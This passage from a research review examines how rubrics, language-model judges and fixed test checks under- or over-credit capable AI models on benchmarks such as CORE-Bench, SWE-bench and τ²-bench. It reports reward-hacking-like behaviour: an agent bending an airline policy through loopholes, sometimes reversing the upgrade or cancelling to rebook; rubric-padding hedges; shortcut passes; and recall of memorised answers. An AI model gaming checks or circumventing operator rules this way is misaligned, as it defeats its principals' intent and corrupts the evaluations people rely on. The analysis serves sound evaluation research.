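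In one example, literal criteria penalised the better reply. A user in rural Nigeria asked whether lidocaine, a local anaesthetic, was available in the village. The physicians' rubric gave GPT-5.2 Thinking 0.705 and Gemini 3 Flash 0.410, but three criteria in the generated rubric favoured Gemini. The first rewarded an explicit disclaimer, which GPT-5.2 didn't include, though it did tell the user when to see a clinician. The second required that if the reply mentioned that lidocaine is an essential medicine, it do so correctly. GPT-5.2 didn't mention this and failed anyway. The third prohibited promoting brand names, and GPT-5.2 lost part of the credit because it noted that lidocaine is also sold as Xylocaine. Pruning removed all three criteria, which together had put GPT-5.2 4.3 weighted points behind Gemini on a scale where the most important criteria are worth 5 each.

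A criterion can have a negative edge and still be fair. The method assumes that the stronger model's replies are better, which is part of what a test for mismatch has to establish. If strong models have a bad habit that weak ones lack, a criterion that penalizes it will also have a negative edge. The comparison was also between a strong model, GPT-5.1, and a much weaker one, Llama 3.1 8B, so it may miss criteria that misjudge one leading model relative to another.

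In *QUBRIC*, by contrast, the stronger model scored higher, though the comparison favours it by design. Zhang and colleagues had a language model write each rubric by comparing a reply from a stronger "teacher" model with one from the model in training, then turning what the weaker reply lacked into criteria. On their shopping rubrics, the teacher met 84.6% of the criteria on a single attempt and Qwen2.5-32B met 60.4%. Applying such a rubric literally helps models that resemble the teacher, but it could hurt models that have overtaken the teacher and answer differently.

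None of these comparisons includes human verdicts on the same criteria for models of different strength, so they can't show how much of a strong model's lost credit is undeserved. They also don't show that stronger models qualify their answers more often.

### Hedging and abstention

The reply about drug X and kidney failure states an additional fact with full confidence. A hedge, such as "Drug X is probably the first choice", makes the original claim with less confidence. Replying "I don't know" or only asking for more information is an abstention. A grader may have good reasons to credit the kidney failure exception but not a hedge or an abstention.

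Right-or-wrong grading gives an abstention the same zero as a wrong answer. If a correct answer earns one point, a model with a 20% chance of being right gains 0.2 points on average by guessing and nothing by abstaining. "Why Language Models Hallucinate", a 2025 paper by OpenAI researchers, argues that this kind of grading penalizes "I don't know".

Chae and colleagues' multiple-choice questions show the effect on a ranking. Each question depends on two legal documents, and one of the options is that the question can't be answered. With both documents supplied, two of the models they tested responded as follows:

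| | GPT-4o | Qwen3-32B |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 85.2% | 86.1% |
| Abstained | 13.4% | 4.5% |
| Wrong | 1.3% | 9.5% |

Qwen3-32B scores slightly higher than GPT-4o on accuracy, even though it gives seven times as many wrong answers. GPT-4o would lead if the scoring deducted more than about a tenth of a point for each wrong answer.

But a strict grader is right to give GPT-4o no credit for those abstentions, because the documents contained the answer and the model failed to work it out. The fair complaint is that a confident mistake gets the same score. When Chae and colleagues withheld one of the documents, "cannot be determined" became the correct option. GPT-4o chose it 72.1% of the time and Qwen3-32B 54.4%, and the same right-or-wrong marking now gave them credit for abstaining. An answer key can credit abstention if its author has considered when abstaining is correct.

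Model-written rubrics often don't account for requests that call for a qualified answer. In one *RubricBench* task, a user asks what the savings will be on 120,000 over 30 years, without giving an interest rate. The human rubric requires the reply to notice the missing rate and ask for it. The model-written rubric checks the arithmetic, so it rejects a reply that asks for the rate and accepts one that assumes 3% and calculates. In another task, a user wants code that converts every possible query from one database language to another. The human rubric requires an admission that this is unrealistic, while the model-written one requires completeness and rejects the reply containing that admission.

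The pattern is strongest on safety questions, where the human rubrics spell out when a reply should refuse. Judges picked the better reply 25% to 39% of the time with rubrics they had generated themselves, well below chance, and 89% to 95% of the time with human rubrics. In their review of *RubricBench* errors, Zhang and colleagues found that judges still had trouble with human rubrics that called for abstention or rejection.

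These cases concern limits and missing information, and they don't show how judges treat a correct answer that just sounds less sure. Criteria can also reward hedging. In one medical example from *Rubricon*, a user describes a friend with throat swelling and difficulty breathing after eating peanuts. An automatically added criterion penalised stating the diagnosis with absolute certainty. Claude Sonnet 4.6 failed it for writing that the symptoms were anaphylaxis, a life-threatening allergic reaction, while Gemini 2.5 Flash passed with "could be anaphylaxis". Claude's reply had ranked higher under the physicians' rubric, but the new criterion helped put Gemini's ahead until *Rubricon* removed it.

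Graders have good reason to be strict with hedges. "X or Y, depending on the patient" is compatible with an answer key of X or of Y. If a grader accepts any reply that mentions the right drug among several, a model can pass by listing them all. Training can push models toward hedging. When Zhang and colleagues trained a model on the original, broadly worded questions for *QUBRIC*, its replies grew 56% longer and used 114% more hedging language, while its reward on held-out questions fell. They interpreted this as padding that exploits the rubric.

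A useful test is whether the reply makes a claim that could be wrong. "Drug X except in kidney failure" recommends X for everyone else and names a specific exception, and a specialist can check both. "It depends on the patient" gives the specialist almost nothing to check. "Probably X" falls in between. It names one drug, so right-or-wrong marking can treat it as X, but such marking can't reward a model whose "probably" is well judged.

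### Remedies and their cost in false acceptances

The most direct fix is to list acceptable alternatives in the criterion. For the drug question, the criterion could read "names X as the first choice for most patients; also accept replies that exclude kidney failure, or that recommend starting with X". *Rubricon* takes a looser approach and instructs the model that writes the rubric to treat the expert's answer as one example, so other good answers still pass.

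A list helps only with alternatives that somebody foresaw. If a reply gives a correct but unlisted exception for pregnancy, the judge has to guess whether to accept it. Adding "accept any exception" would let that reply pass, but it would also pass one that wrongly excludes everyone over 40. "Accept any correct exception" works only if the judge can identify correct exceptions, and judges are least reliable when they lack the knowledge to do so.

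*QUBRIC* distinguishes criteria that contain the knowledge needed for marking from criteria that leave it to the judge. A criterion such as "Recommends the correct first treatment" accepts any valid answer but relies on the judge's medical knowledge, which "Recommends drug X" avoids by fixing the expected answer. Other judges agreed with Claude Sonnet 4 more closely on criteria that contained the knowledge (an average kappa of 0.72 against 0.61), although only 59 verdicts concerned the other type. Judges who agree can still all mark too literally, as the web-form criteria show.

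Telling judges to mark concepts instead of wording addresses that problem, but judges differ greatly in how far they go. Zhang and colleagues compared five judges with human verdicts on 100 rubric criteria in *QUBRIC*, where the standard prompt tells judges to score concepts:

| Judge | Wrongly accepted | Wrongly rejected |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 25 | 0 |
| Qwen3-235B | 16 | 1 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 15 | 2 |
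| Claude Sonnet 4 | 1 | 13 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 1 | 18 |

No judge had both few false rejections and few false acceptances. Replacing Claude Sonnet 4.6 with DeepSeek-V3.1 would remove 18 false rejections but add 24 false acceptances. The sample is small, and the annotators could see the judges' verdicts and reasoning, which may have influenced them. Even so, the differences are large enough that the choice of judge can matter as much as the wording of the prompt.

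Another remedy is to mark each answer twice. In *Evaluating AI Grading on Real-World Handwritten College Mathematics*, Yu, Liu and colleagues (2026) wrote two rubrics for calculus questions at the University of California, Irvine. A fixed rubric awarded points for the steps of a standard solution, while a flexible one allowed for unusual but valid approaches. A judge applied each rubric separately, and the student received the higher score. On the two quizzes they compared in each of two courses, this score was closer to the teaching assistants' marks than the score from either rubric alone. The flexible rubric sometimes gave less credit than the fixed one, when individually correct steps didn't add up to a coherent solution.

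Taking the higher score keeps every undeserved point that either rubric awards. Yu and colleagues measured how far scores were from the assistants' marks, which doesn't show how often undeserved points were kept. Suppose each of two rubrics rejects 15% of correct answers and accepts 3% of wrong ones, roughly the rates in Chae and colleagues' audit. If the errors are independent and an answer passes when either rubric passes it, the combination rejects about 2% of correct answers and accepts about 6% of wrong ones.

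Real errors overlap, so the benefit would be smaller. Rao and Callison-Burch examined the answers where Jev, the other decision model in their study, was most confidently wrong on graded criteria. The language-model judges made the same mistake in 96% of their verdicts, when about 50% would have been expected if their errors were independent. The median verdict of several judges was never significantly more accurate than the best single judge. Errors may overlap less between two rubrics that test different things than between two judges applying the same criterion, but these studies did not measure that.

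Whether a more lenient rubric is better depends on how accurate the models under test are. In the illustration with independent errors, leniency restores about 2.6 points of deserved credit to a model with a true score of 20%, but adds about 2.3 points of undeserved credit. For a model with a true score of 90%, it restores 11.5 points and adds only 0.3 undeserved points. A strict rubric that was a sensible choice when most answers were wrong can therefore become a poor one as models improve, even if it treats every model alike.

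## How fixed checks fail correct work by capable agents

A fixed check in code accepts only what its author wrote it to accept, whereas a judge can be told to accept good answers that nobody foresaw. Authors often write these checks when models can do few of the tasks. The consequences are clearest for agents, which are language models running inside a scaffold (software that lets them use tools and act over many steps). An agent can reach a correct result by many routes, and the check's author has usually tried only one or two.

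Designers find mistakes in a check mainly by looking at answers it has marked. Suppose the best agent solves 20 of a new benchmark's 100 tasks, and the designers repair every faulty check that those 20 answers expose. Eight of the other 80 checks also reject correct answers, but nobody notices because no agent has produced a correct answer to those tasks. A later agent that solves all 100 tasks loses credit for those eight. Its false rejection rate is 8%, while the older agent's is zero. The difference grows if stronger agents also solve more tasks in ways the designers didn't think of.

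### CORE-Bench, from 42% to 95%

CORE-Bench tests whether agents can reproduce published research. In its hardest version, an agent gets a paper's code and data and must install the software, run the analysis and answer questions about the results. The 45 tasks come from computer science, social science and medicine. When the benchmark was new, the best agents solved about 20%.

In late 2025, CORE-Bench's developers reported a score of 42% for Claude Opus 4.5, then Anthropic's newest model. About a week later, their follow-up, *CORE-Bench is solved (using Opus 4.5 with Claude Code)*, reported 95%. Nicholas Carlini, a researcher at Anthropic, had run the same model in Claude Code, Anthropic's own scaffold, instead of CORE-Agent, the benchmark's standard scaffold. That raised the score to 78% under the same grading. Carlini also pointed out grading errors. The developers checked them, re-marked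 the model's answers to eight tasks as correct, and removed a ninth task because its dataset was no longer online.

About two-thirds of the 53-point rise therefore came with the new scaffold, and one-third with the corrections to marking and tasks. The percentages on the official leaderboard, *CORE-Bench Hard*, correspond to 19 of 45 tasks, then 35 of 45, then 42 of 44. Adding the eight answers to the 35 would give 43 rather than 42, so presumably either one of the eight or the removed task had already passed. Either way, the original check rejected seven or eight of 42 correct answers, a false rejection rate of 17% to 19%.

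Other models gained less from Claude Code, and one lost. These are the scores before any re-marking:

| Model | CORE-Agent | Claude Code |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.5 | 42% | 78% |
| Sonnet 4.5 | 44% | 62% |
| Opus 4.1 | 51% | 42% |
| Sonnet 4 | 33% | 47% |

The developers weren't sure why. The newer models may be better tuned to Claude Code, or CORE-Agent's detailed instructions may have helped weaker models and hindered stronger ones. If the second explanation is right, the standard scaffold also understated the stronger model's ability, but a better grader wouldn't have corrected this, because the agent really did fail the tasks.

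One of several causes of the grading errors was the range of answers the check accepted. To allow for random variation, the developers had run each paper's code three times and accepted any number within a 95% prediction interval, the range in which a fourth run should fall. By the usual formula for three runs, that range is the average plus or minus about five standard deviations. If the runs give 96.0, 96.1 and 96.2, the check accepts anything from about 95.6 to 96.6. If all three give 96.124991, the standard deviation is zero and the check accepts only that number. The check was therefore strictest on papers whose code gave the same result every time. In an example from Anthropic, it failed an agent that answered "96.12" when the expected value was "96.124991…".

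Other questions were vague enough to have more than one valid reading. Opus 4.5 in Claude Code also often solved a task with a correct technique slightly different from the one the developers expected. They concluded that "many grading errors only surface with capable agents".

That conclusion describes a grader-capability mismatch, and it comes from people who read the answers. But the re-marking covered only one run. The leaderboard shows a manually validated score only for Opus 4.5 in Claude Code, so there is no weaker model's false rejection rate to compare with the 17% to 19%. A zero-width interval would also reject "96.12" from a weak agent. The unforeseen techniques are better evidence that ability matters, because they concern what the stronger agent did differently.

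### Searching the logs in both directions

Six months later, several of the same researchers published a much more thorough check in *Life After Benchmark Saturation* (Nadgir, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026). They searched the logs of every command their top-performing agents ran and every result they got. For this they used Docent, a tool in which language models flag behavior that matches a written description. They then read all the failed and flagged tasks by hand.

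When the check had failed an answer, they looked for signs that the agent had done the task and answered correctly. When it had passed an answer, they looked for a faulty reproduction or a wrong final calculation. For every task, they also asked whether an agent could get the answer without running the analysis, for instance by reading it from a file that came with the code.

They then compared the grade with the agent's work. If the agent had followed a sound process and computed the right result but failed, they edited the task or its grading. If it had passed by using a result already in the files, they removed the task. They let a pass stand if the agent had done the work in a way they hadn't foreseen, such as running only the necessary part of the code or writing its own script to calculate the answer properly.

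Nadgir and colleagues found errors in 15 of the 45 tasks:

| Error | Tasks |
|---|---|
| Check too rigid, or several answers were correct | 7 |
| Question unclear or mistaken | 3 |
| Official answer wrong | 1 |
| Task unsolvable | 4 |

The incorrect official answer gave the lowest value on a graph when the question asked for the highest. The first three kinds of problem, which affect 11 tasks in all, can cause a grader to reject correct work. An unsolvable task also lowers every agent's score, but usually because it has no correct answer.

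Some rigid checks made the opposite mistake to the one in the "96.12" case. One paper's code printed an accuracy at full precision in a text file and rounded it in a figure. The official answer came from the figure, so an agent that reported the unrounded number failed. Another paper's results contained three p-values that fitted the question, but the check accepted only one.

The corrected grading script accepts all three p-values, and it accepts unrounded numbers where the official answer is rounded. It also adds a small tolerance at each end of the prediction interval, using the default settings of a standard Python function. Near 96, that tolerance is about 0.001, which covers tiny differences between computers but not the 0.005 error in "96.12". A rounded answer like that could still fail unless someone also edited the task.

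Weak agents had exposed few of these problems because they seldom got far enough to report a number for the check to reject. Before the recent models, one of the most common failures on CORE-Bench was that agents couldn't install compatible versions of the software they needed to run the analysis. In one task, the developers' three original runs had all given the same answer. Nadgir and colleagues ran the code again only after several capable agents had failed the task without any visible mistake, and found from two more runs that the result varied.

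The search also found 20 tasks with shortcuts. In one, the question asked for the label of the blue line in a graph, and an agent could guess it from the order in which the plotting software assigns colors. In another, an agent could get the answer by counting rows in a data file, without reproducing anything. Four of the 20 also had errors, so 31 of the 45 tasks had at least one problem.

Shortcuts complicate a claim of under-crediting because they inflate scores. Suppose an agent passes 35 tasks, six of them by shortcuts, and fails ten, seven of which it should have passed. Re-marking only the failures raises the score to 42, but also removing the six undeserved passes brings it down to 36. The December 2025 re-marking changed individual answers only from wrong to correct, so its 95% may overstate how well Opus 4.5 reproduces research. The 20 tasks don't show by how much, because an agent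 may solve a task honestly even when a shortcut exists.

Capable agents also find shortcuts that weaker ones miss, so as ability rises, a fixed check can wrongly pass more answers as well as wrongly fail more. A list of wrongly failed answers isn't enough to determine which effect is larger.

On the corrected 39-task benchmark, Opus 4.5 scored 89.7% in Claude Code, between its original score of 78% and its re-marked score of 95%. Ten of the tasks are new, so the scores aren't strictly comparable. The same model scored 82.1% in CORE-Agent, a gap of three tasks, compared with 16 on the old version. Part of the scaffold's apparent effect may therefore have depended on the old tasks and their marking, or on settings that changed between the two tests. Scaffolds still mattered a great deal for some models. GPT-5.4 scored 94.9% in OpenAI's Codex CLI and 51.3% in CORE-Agent.

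Few of the remaining failures look like the old grading errors. Nadgir and colleagues sorted 56 failures on the corrected benchmark by cause, and only three came from rounding, precision or answer format. In the largest group, 18 failures, the agent had reported the wrong quantity or miscalculated.

### Unit tests that require one particular fix

SWE-bench, a much more widely used benchmark, has a similar problem when grading code. Each task comes from a real bug report or feature request that a programmer resolved in an open-source Python project. The agent gets the report or request and the code as it stood before the programmer's change. To pass, the agent's version must satisfy tests that the original code failed, without breaking anything that worked before. The agent never sees these tests, which came with the programmer's change.

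Tests that a programmer submits with a fix can easily reject other correct solutions. OpenAI explains in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* that these tests are there to check that particular change, and needn't accept every other way of solving the problem.

OpenAI has known since at least 2024 that some tests in SWE-bench are too specific, a problem that *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* listed among the benchmark's main faults. OpenAI had software engineers review 1,699 problems, with three engineers on each, and kept 500 that seemed sound as SWE-bench Verified. For the next year and a half, AI companies regularly reported scores on it when they released new models.

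OpenAI stopped using SWE-bench Verified in February 2026. The best score had risen only from 74.9% to 80.9% over the previous six months, and the company wanted to know whether the remaining failures were the models' fault. At least six engineers examined each of the 138 problems that its o3 model had not consistently solved in 64 attempts. According to OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), 82 of these problems (59.4%) had serious flaws in the tests or the description.

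In 49 of the 138 problems, the tests required implementation details that the description didn't mention. One task was to make a diagram tool recognise type hints, which are notes in Python code that record what kind of value a variable holds. The tests tried to import a function called "get_annotation", a name that the programmer had chosen and that didn't appear in the description. An agent could make the tool work perfectly and still fail with an import error before any of the tests ran.

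In another 26 problems, the tests checked for things nobody had asked for. In one of them, a programmer had fixed three faults in a mathematical function at once. Agents received a description of only one fault, but the tests covered all three, so agents often fixed the one described and still failed. The remaining seven problems had flaws of other kinds.

These figures count flawed problems. They don't give a false rejection rate, because OpenAI didn't report how many correct solutions the tests rejected for each model. OpenAI also examined problems that a strong model had trouble with, where faulty tests are concentrated. The tests for the other 362 problems had consistently accepted o3's solutions. Even if all of those tests were sound, the 82 flawed problems would make up 16% of the benchmark. A model that passed every other problem would score about 84%, close to where progress had slowed.

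A model can pass an unfair test if it learned the answer during training. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one, the tests required a new Django setting called "edit_only" that the task description didn't explicitly ask for. The model wrote in its reasoning that the setting might have been added around version 4.1, which it could have learned from public release notes. OpenAI also got models from three companies, including its own, to reproduce fixes or details of the task descriptions from memory.

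Memory of this kind can hide false rejections. A model that remembers the original programmer's choices will pass the narrow tests more often than an equally able model that works out its own solution. If newer models have seen more of the benchmark in training, their false rejection rate could fall even though the tests are as unfair as before.

OpenAI recommended SWE-Bench Pro as a replacement, but withdrew the recommendation after examining that benchmark too. An automated review, with a researcher making the final judgment, found 200 broken tasks among the 731 public ones, and a separate review by engineers found 249. The main faults again included overly strict tests, but also tests so incomplete that an unfinished fix could pass. Models can still pass broken tasks. OpenAI considers about 30% of the tasks broken and the best model passed 80.3%, so the broken tasks it passed must make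 up at least a tenth of the benchmark.

The way auditors choose tasks probably affects which fault they find most often. OpenAI's study of SWE-bench Verified started with problems a model had failed and found mostly strict tests. *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, an independent audit of 100 random problems from the newer benchmark, found that leniency was the most common fault. The benchmarks differ, but on any benchmark a sample of failures can contain false rejections but not false acceptances.

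The simplest fix is to test only what the task description asks for. Anthropic cites a task in Terminal-Bench, a test of command-line work, that asked for a script without saying where to save it, though the tests checked only one location. Adding the location to the description prevents the false rejection without making the tests easier to cheat. Anthropic also advises designers to grade what an agent produced rather than the steps it took, and to treat a task that no attempt passes as probably broken.

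### Stopping at the stated threshold

Sometimes the task description is clear, but the check contradicts it. Anthropic reports that METR, an organisation that measures what AI agents can do, found several tasks that told agents to reach a stated score but required them to exceed it to pass. If a task said to train a model to 90% accuracy and the check required more than 90%, an agent that stopped at 90% would fail, while one that ignored the target and reached 93% would pass. According to Anthropic, this penalised its Claude models for following instructions and rewarded models that didn't.

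Only an agent that can reach the threshold can lose credit this way, since one that gets stuck at 70% fails under either rule. Among agents that can reach it, the fault penalises obedience rather than skill. Whether this creates a mismatch between scores and ability depends on whether stronger models are also more obedient, which the example doesn't show.

METR measures a task's length by how long it takes a person, and estimates a model's time horizon as the task length at which the model succeeds half the time. In January 2026 it revised its task collection, removing 15 tasks and changing the definitions of 40 more, generally because the description was confusing, agents could easily cheat, or the scoring contained errors (METR, *Time Horizon 1.1*, 2026). Estimates for recent models then rose, with GPT-5's going from 138 minutes to 214 and Opus 4.5's from 289 to 320, while the estimate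 for one version of GPT-4 fell from 8.5 minutes to 3.6.

Correcting a grader that had favored weak models would produce the same pattern, but METR attributes the changes mainly to the new mix of tasks and to random variation. It added 73 tasks and more than doubled the number that take people eight hours or longer. The confidence intervals are also wide, so these estimates are poor evidence about the grading errors.

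### The flight booking

In the cases so far, reading the work made it fairly clear that the agent had done what it was asked. This is less clear for a task in τ²-bench, where an agent plays a customer-service worker who must follow a company's written policy, and another model plays the customer.

A customer wants to move a flight booked in basic economy, the cheapest fare. The airline's policy forbids changes to such flights, but it lets any passenger change cabin, including those in basic economy, and lets passengers in higher cabins change their flights. Opus 4.5 used these two rules and proposed to upgrade the customer first and then move the flight. The check accepts only a refusal, so it marked this as a failure.

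Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 4.5* calls the solution "insightful (and legitimate)", and there is a good case for that. The policy explicitly permits each step, and the airline could have prohibited combining them but hadn't. The model recognised that the customer would have to pay more. The airline would sell a more expensive ticket, and the customer would get the flexibility that comes with it. A human agent who suggested this would probably be considered good at the job.

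Anthropic's own system card for the model, a technical report published with the release, supports the view that the route breached the policy. It describes the route as a way to reach an outcome "the policy was designed to prevent". Sometimes the model also planned to move the customer back to the cheaper cabin afterwards, which would leave them with a changed basic economy ticket, the outcome the rule forbids. In other runs, it cancelled the booking and made a new one, reasoning that this wasn't a modification. The behavior seemed to come from sympathy for customers in distress, such as one whose relative had died. An airline has reason to worry about an agent that reads the rules more loosely when a customer's circumstances are sad. The launch announcement also acknowledges that finding clever ways around a restriction could, in other settings, count as reward hacking, which means exploiting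 the wording of a goal instead of achieving it.

A check that passes only a refusal fails both versions, though they deserve different marks. If the customer pays for the upgrade and keeps it, the agent has followed a fair reading of the policy, and failing it is a false rejection. A strict examiner could reasonably fail an agent that reverses the upgrade once the flight has moved, because that defeats the purpose of the rule. The usual remedy, grading the outcome instead of the route, doesn't help because the dispute is over whether the changed flight is an acceptable outcome.

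When Anthropic reworded the policy to explicitly rule out every path to a modification, the model stopped using the loopholes. This suggests that the model had been following the rules as it understood them, and that the task had left out the rule that the check enforced. Anthropic advises against using the airline tasks to compare models. Under the original wording, a model could pass because it never noticed that an upgrade was possible.

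## Evidence that graders are even-handed or too generous

People found the airline task, like most of the agent cases, by looking for good work that a check had failed. Researchers who start from a full set of answers, including passes, often reach a different conclusion. Some find that judges agree closely with one another or with people, and others find that judges pass far too many answers.

### Exam questions with official answers

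Lin (2026), in *Grading Needs a Rubric, Not Intelligence*, makes the most direct case against the claim. The argument is that a judge with the official answer only has to apply it, so a cheap model can grade as well as an expensive one. (This is a separate study from *Do Before You Judge*, whose lead author is also called Lin.)

The test used 24 open-ended questions from Taiwan's national exams, in eight subjects including mathematics, chemistry and civics. A leading model, GPT-5.6 Sol, read the exam papers once and extracted each question, along with the official answer and scoring criteria if the examiners had published them. Two cheaper models, GPT-5.6 Luna and Claude Sonnet 5, then answered the questions at three levels of reasoning effort. These six configurations also served as judges. Each judge marked the six sets of answers, an empty answer sheet and a sheet of official answers three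 times each, for 3,456 verdicts in total.

Lin then split the variation in the models' scores by source. The answer being marked explained 95.6%, and the judge's identity only 0.2%. The other 4.3% was interaction, meaning a judge was harsher or more lenient on a particular answer than its usual level would predict. More reasoning effort raised Luna's score as a writer from 0.790 of full marks to 0.934, but barely changed the marks it gave as a judge.

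Using leading models as judges changed the scores little. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5 gave average scores between 0.845 and 0.867, compared with 0.862 to 0.889 from cheaper judges grading the same answers. If weak judges were failing good answers that were too difficult for them to assess, stronger judges should have given higher scores, but they gave slightly lower ones.

The judges' reliability depended mostly on having the official answer. On 12 of the questions, Lin removed parts of the rubric and had the six judges mark all the answers again. Reliability here is the share of score variation that reflects differences between answers, on a scale where 1 means the judges are interchangeable. It was 0.880 with the full rubric and 0.888 with the official answer alone, but fell to 0.628 with neither. Without either, the judges were also more generous, and scores rose by 0.074 of full marks.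 They could still tell answers apart on a mathematics question they could solve themselves, but much less well on questions where they needed the official answer.

Removing only the detailed criteria raised scores by 0.016. If literal criteria had been causing many false rejections on these questions, the rise should have been larger, unless the judges were matching responses just as literally against the official answer.

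No human marked any of the answers, which limits what the agreement between judges can prove. If all six judges wrongly rejected "drug X except in kidney failure", the calculation would attribute the low score to the answer, because every judge gave it, and the mistake would be included in the 95.6% attributed to the answers. Only errors that differ from judge to judge fall outside that figure.

The sheet of official answers is a partial substitute for human marks. The judges gave it an average score of 0.990, and at least 0.9 in 285 of 288 gradings. This is good evidence that they accept answers identical to the key, but it doesn't test whether they accept correct answers that differ from it.

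The study's best configuration averaged 0.934, so even if all its answers were perfect, the judges withheld less than 7% of the marks. This puts an upper limit on under-crediting for questions of this kind. But scores this high make it hard to see how judges treat two very good answers, and exam questions with settled answers give a model little reason to add exceptions. Only two models answered the questions, and Sonnet 5's scores barely changed with effort, so the evidence that judges reward better answers comes from Luna alone.

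### Judges that pass flawed work

Experts who marked the same answers as automated judges have often found the judges too generous. In *QEDBENCH* (Gonzalez, Amiri Bavandpour and colleagues, 2026), 48 experts spent more than 1,000 hours marking proofs by five models. The 272 problems were at advanced undergraduate or early graduate level. The experts were told to give full credit to any complete proof, including one that took an unexpected route. Seven judges then marked the same proofs, using rubrics the experts had refined.

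The experts passed 67.7% of the proofs, and every judge passed more. DeepSeek-V3 came closest with 72.2%, while Llama 4 Maverick passed 90.2%. The judges accepted between 38.0% and 74.8% of the proofs the experts failed, and rejected at most 12.3% of those the experts passed. Even GPT-5.2 Pro, which accepted the fewest bad proofs, sometimes gave a quarter or half of the marks to a response that contained only the problem statement and an error message.

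But a generous judge can still understate the best model's score. DeepSeek-V3 wrongly accepted 39.6% of bad proofs and wrongly rejected 12.3% of good ones. By the formula for recorded scores, a judge with those error rates overstates true scores below about 76% and understates those above it. The table applies the formula to the two strongest models, assuming that each judge's error rates were the same for both. Llama's false rejection rate, about 2.5%, is calculated from its other figures.

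| | Passed by experts | Expected from DeepSeek-V3 | Expected from Llama 4 Maverick |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.0 Pro | 86% | 81% | 94% |
| GPT-5 Pro | 77% | 77% | 92% |
| Gap in points | 10 | 5 | 2 |

DeepSeek-V3 would lower Gemini 3.0 Pro's score by about five points, and Llama would raise it by eight. Both would narrow Gemini's lead, Llama more than DeepSeek-V3.

Gonzalez and colleagues also came close to testing the claim directly. For each problem, they prepared another rubric with instructions to penalise advanced theorems used without proof, as a teacher might in an undergraduate course. A stronger model is more likely to know such theorems, so this rubric could lower its marks for valid work. DeepSeek-V3's false rejection rate rose from 12.3% to 16.1%, while its false acceptance rate fell to 35.1%. Llama's rates hardly changed. Judges' average score for Gemini 3.0 Pro fell by 0.031,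 compared with 0.017 for Claude Sonnet 4.5, which the experts scored lower.

That difference is in the predicted direction, but it is small and covers two of the five models. The experts also graded only by the original rubric. A proof that skips a derivation can pass under that rubric but deserve to fail under the stricter one, so some of the added "false" rejections were judges following their instructions.

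In particular fields, some judges were harsher than the experts. In algorithms, Grok 4 and Gemini 3 Pro scored proofs 0.07 and 0.05 lower than the experts did, on a scale from 0 to 1. In complex analysis, Grok 4 and DeepSeek-V3 scored them about 0.15 lower. Gonzalez and colleagues think the experts in that field accepted routine steps that a proof left implicit, while the judges deducted points when they weren't written out. A judge could plausibly penalise expert-level work this way, but the benchmark seems to contain few problems in complex analysis. The researchers could classify only six such problems when they searched for solutions online.

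An automated grader was far more generous on a Polish law exam. In *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad, Based on AI Attempting the Exam*, Karp, Kubaszewska and colleagues (2025) tested three models on the qualifying exam for the chamber that hears appeals over public contracts. Each model wrote a judgment in a practice case, and the official jury marked it out of 100. GPT-4o was then given the exam's criteria and the correct legal analysis, and marked the same judgments.

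| | Jury | GPT-4o | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 37 | 88 | +51 |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 30 | 90 | +60 |
| Bielik 2.6 | 8 | 85 | +77 |

The jury gave all three models 0 out of 30 for their use of legal provisions, while GPT-4o gave each of them 28. The jurors wrote that GPT-4.1's judgment looked legitimate unless read carefully, which may be why GPT-4o scored it so highly.

The three models wrote only one judgment each, so the exact figures are unreliable. GPT-4.1 led Bielik by 29 points when the jury graded and by 3 when GPT-4o did, because the weakest work had the most room for undeserved credit. A lenient judge can therefore shrink a strong model's lead without rejecting anything. Someone who saw only GPT-4o's scores might suspect that it was too strict, but making it more lenient would make the problem worse.

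In *RealMath-Eval*, Mao, Xu and colleagues (2026) gave four language-model judges 224 students' answers to high-school mathematics exam problems, with a reference solution and a step-by-step rubric for each problem. The best judge, Qwen 3.5 Plus, differed from the expert mark by at least two points on 26.3% of the answers, and the worst, DeepSeek-V3.2, on 48.7%. When a second person re-marked 50 answers, the two human marks never differed by two points or more.

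Mao and colleagues sorted the 64 answers on which Gemini 3 Pro was off by two points or more:

- In 26, the judge and the expert disagreed about how much a mistake should cost.
- In 20, the expert penalised a gap in the logic more heavily than the judge did.
- In 18, the disagreement was about skipped steps or unusual presentation.

The study also had a category for valid methods that the rubric hadn't foreseen. According to the claim, this is where judges should go wrong, but none of the 64 cases fell into it. In one example, Gemini made the opposite mistake, calling a student's incomplete derivation a "valid alternative method" and giving it 7 points out of 14, while the expert gave it 1. In another, the expert gave 2 points out of 14 to a student who had simplified a formula wrongly at the start. Gemini noticed the error but still gave 11 because the later work followed from it.

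These answers came from students, and the judges marked models' answers more accurately. On 224 model-written solutions to the same problems, Gemini's share of large errors fell from 28.7% to 12.8%, and the other three judges also improved. Mao and colleagues suggest that students' mistakes are harder to mark because a language model finds them less predictable. A strong model's answers might also be hard to mark if its reasoning is unfamiliar, but the study gives no reason to expect the judge to be too harsh rather than too generous. The solutions also came from small models, so the study did not test the judges on a leading model's work.

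### What a "strict" instruction does

The wording of a grader's instructions can matter more than the choice of grader. In *Where LLM Graders Succeed and Break*, Habibullah, Alshoibi and colleagues (2026) had language models mark two university computer science exams after two people had marked every student's work.

With a neutral prompt, the best judges graded as well as people. On a computer-vision exam worth 35 points, the two human marks for a student differed by 2.61 points on average, while Gemini 3 Flash differed from the average of the two by 1.64. Averaging removes some of the human graders' noise, which favours the model, but Gemini also did better in a fairer comparison with each grader separately. Its marks were neither too high nor too low overall, and its errors were concentrated among low-scoring students. A judge that under-credited good work should make its largest errors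 on high-scoring students.

The researchers then told the judges to be harsh, instructing them to award "the MINIMUM defensible score" for flawed work and never to give "partial credit if the task does not run correctly." On the vision exam, 14 of the 17 open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, became unusable, which the researchers defined as an average error of 8 points or more. Three of them gave nearly every student zero.

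The prompt's tone did little harm. Mistral-Small-24B still had an average error of 25 points when the prompt called it a fair assistant instead of a harsh one but kept the rules about withholding credit. Two other strict-sounding prompts without those rules each pushed only 2 of 13 models past the limit. Some judges also gave scores that contradicted their written comments. In two runs that the researchers checked by hand, 20% and 43% of the submissions scored at zero had comments that listed partial credit.

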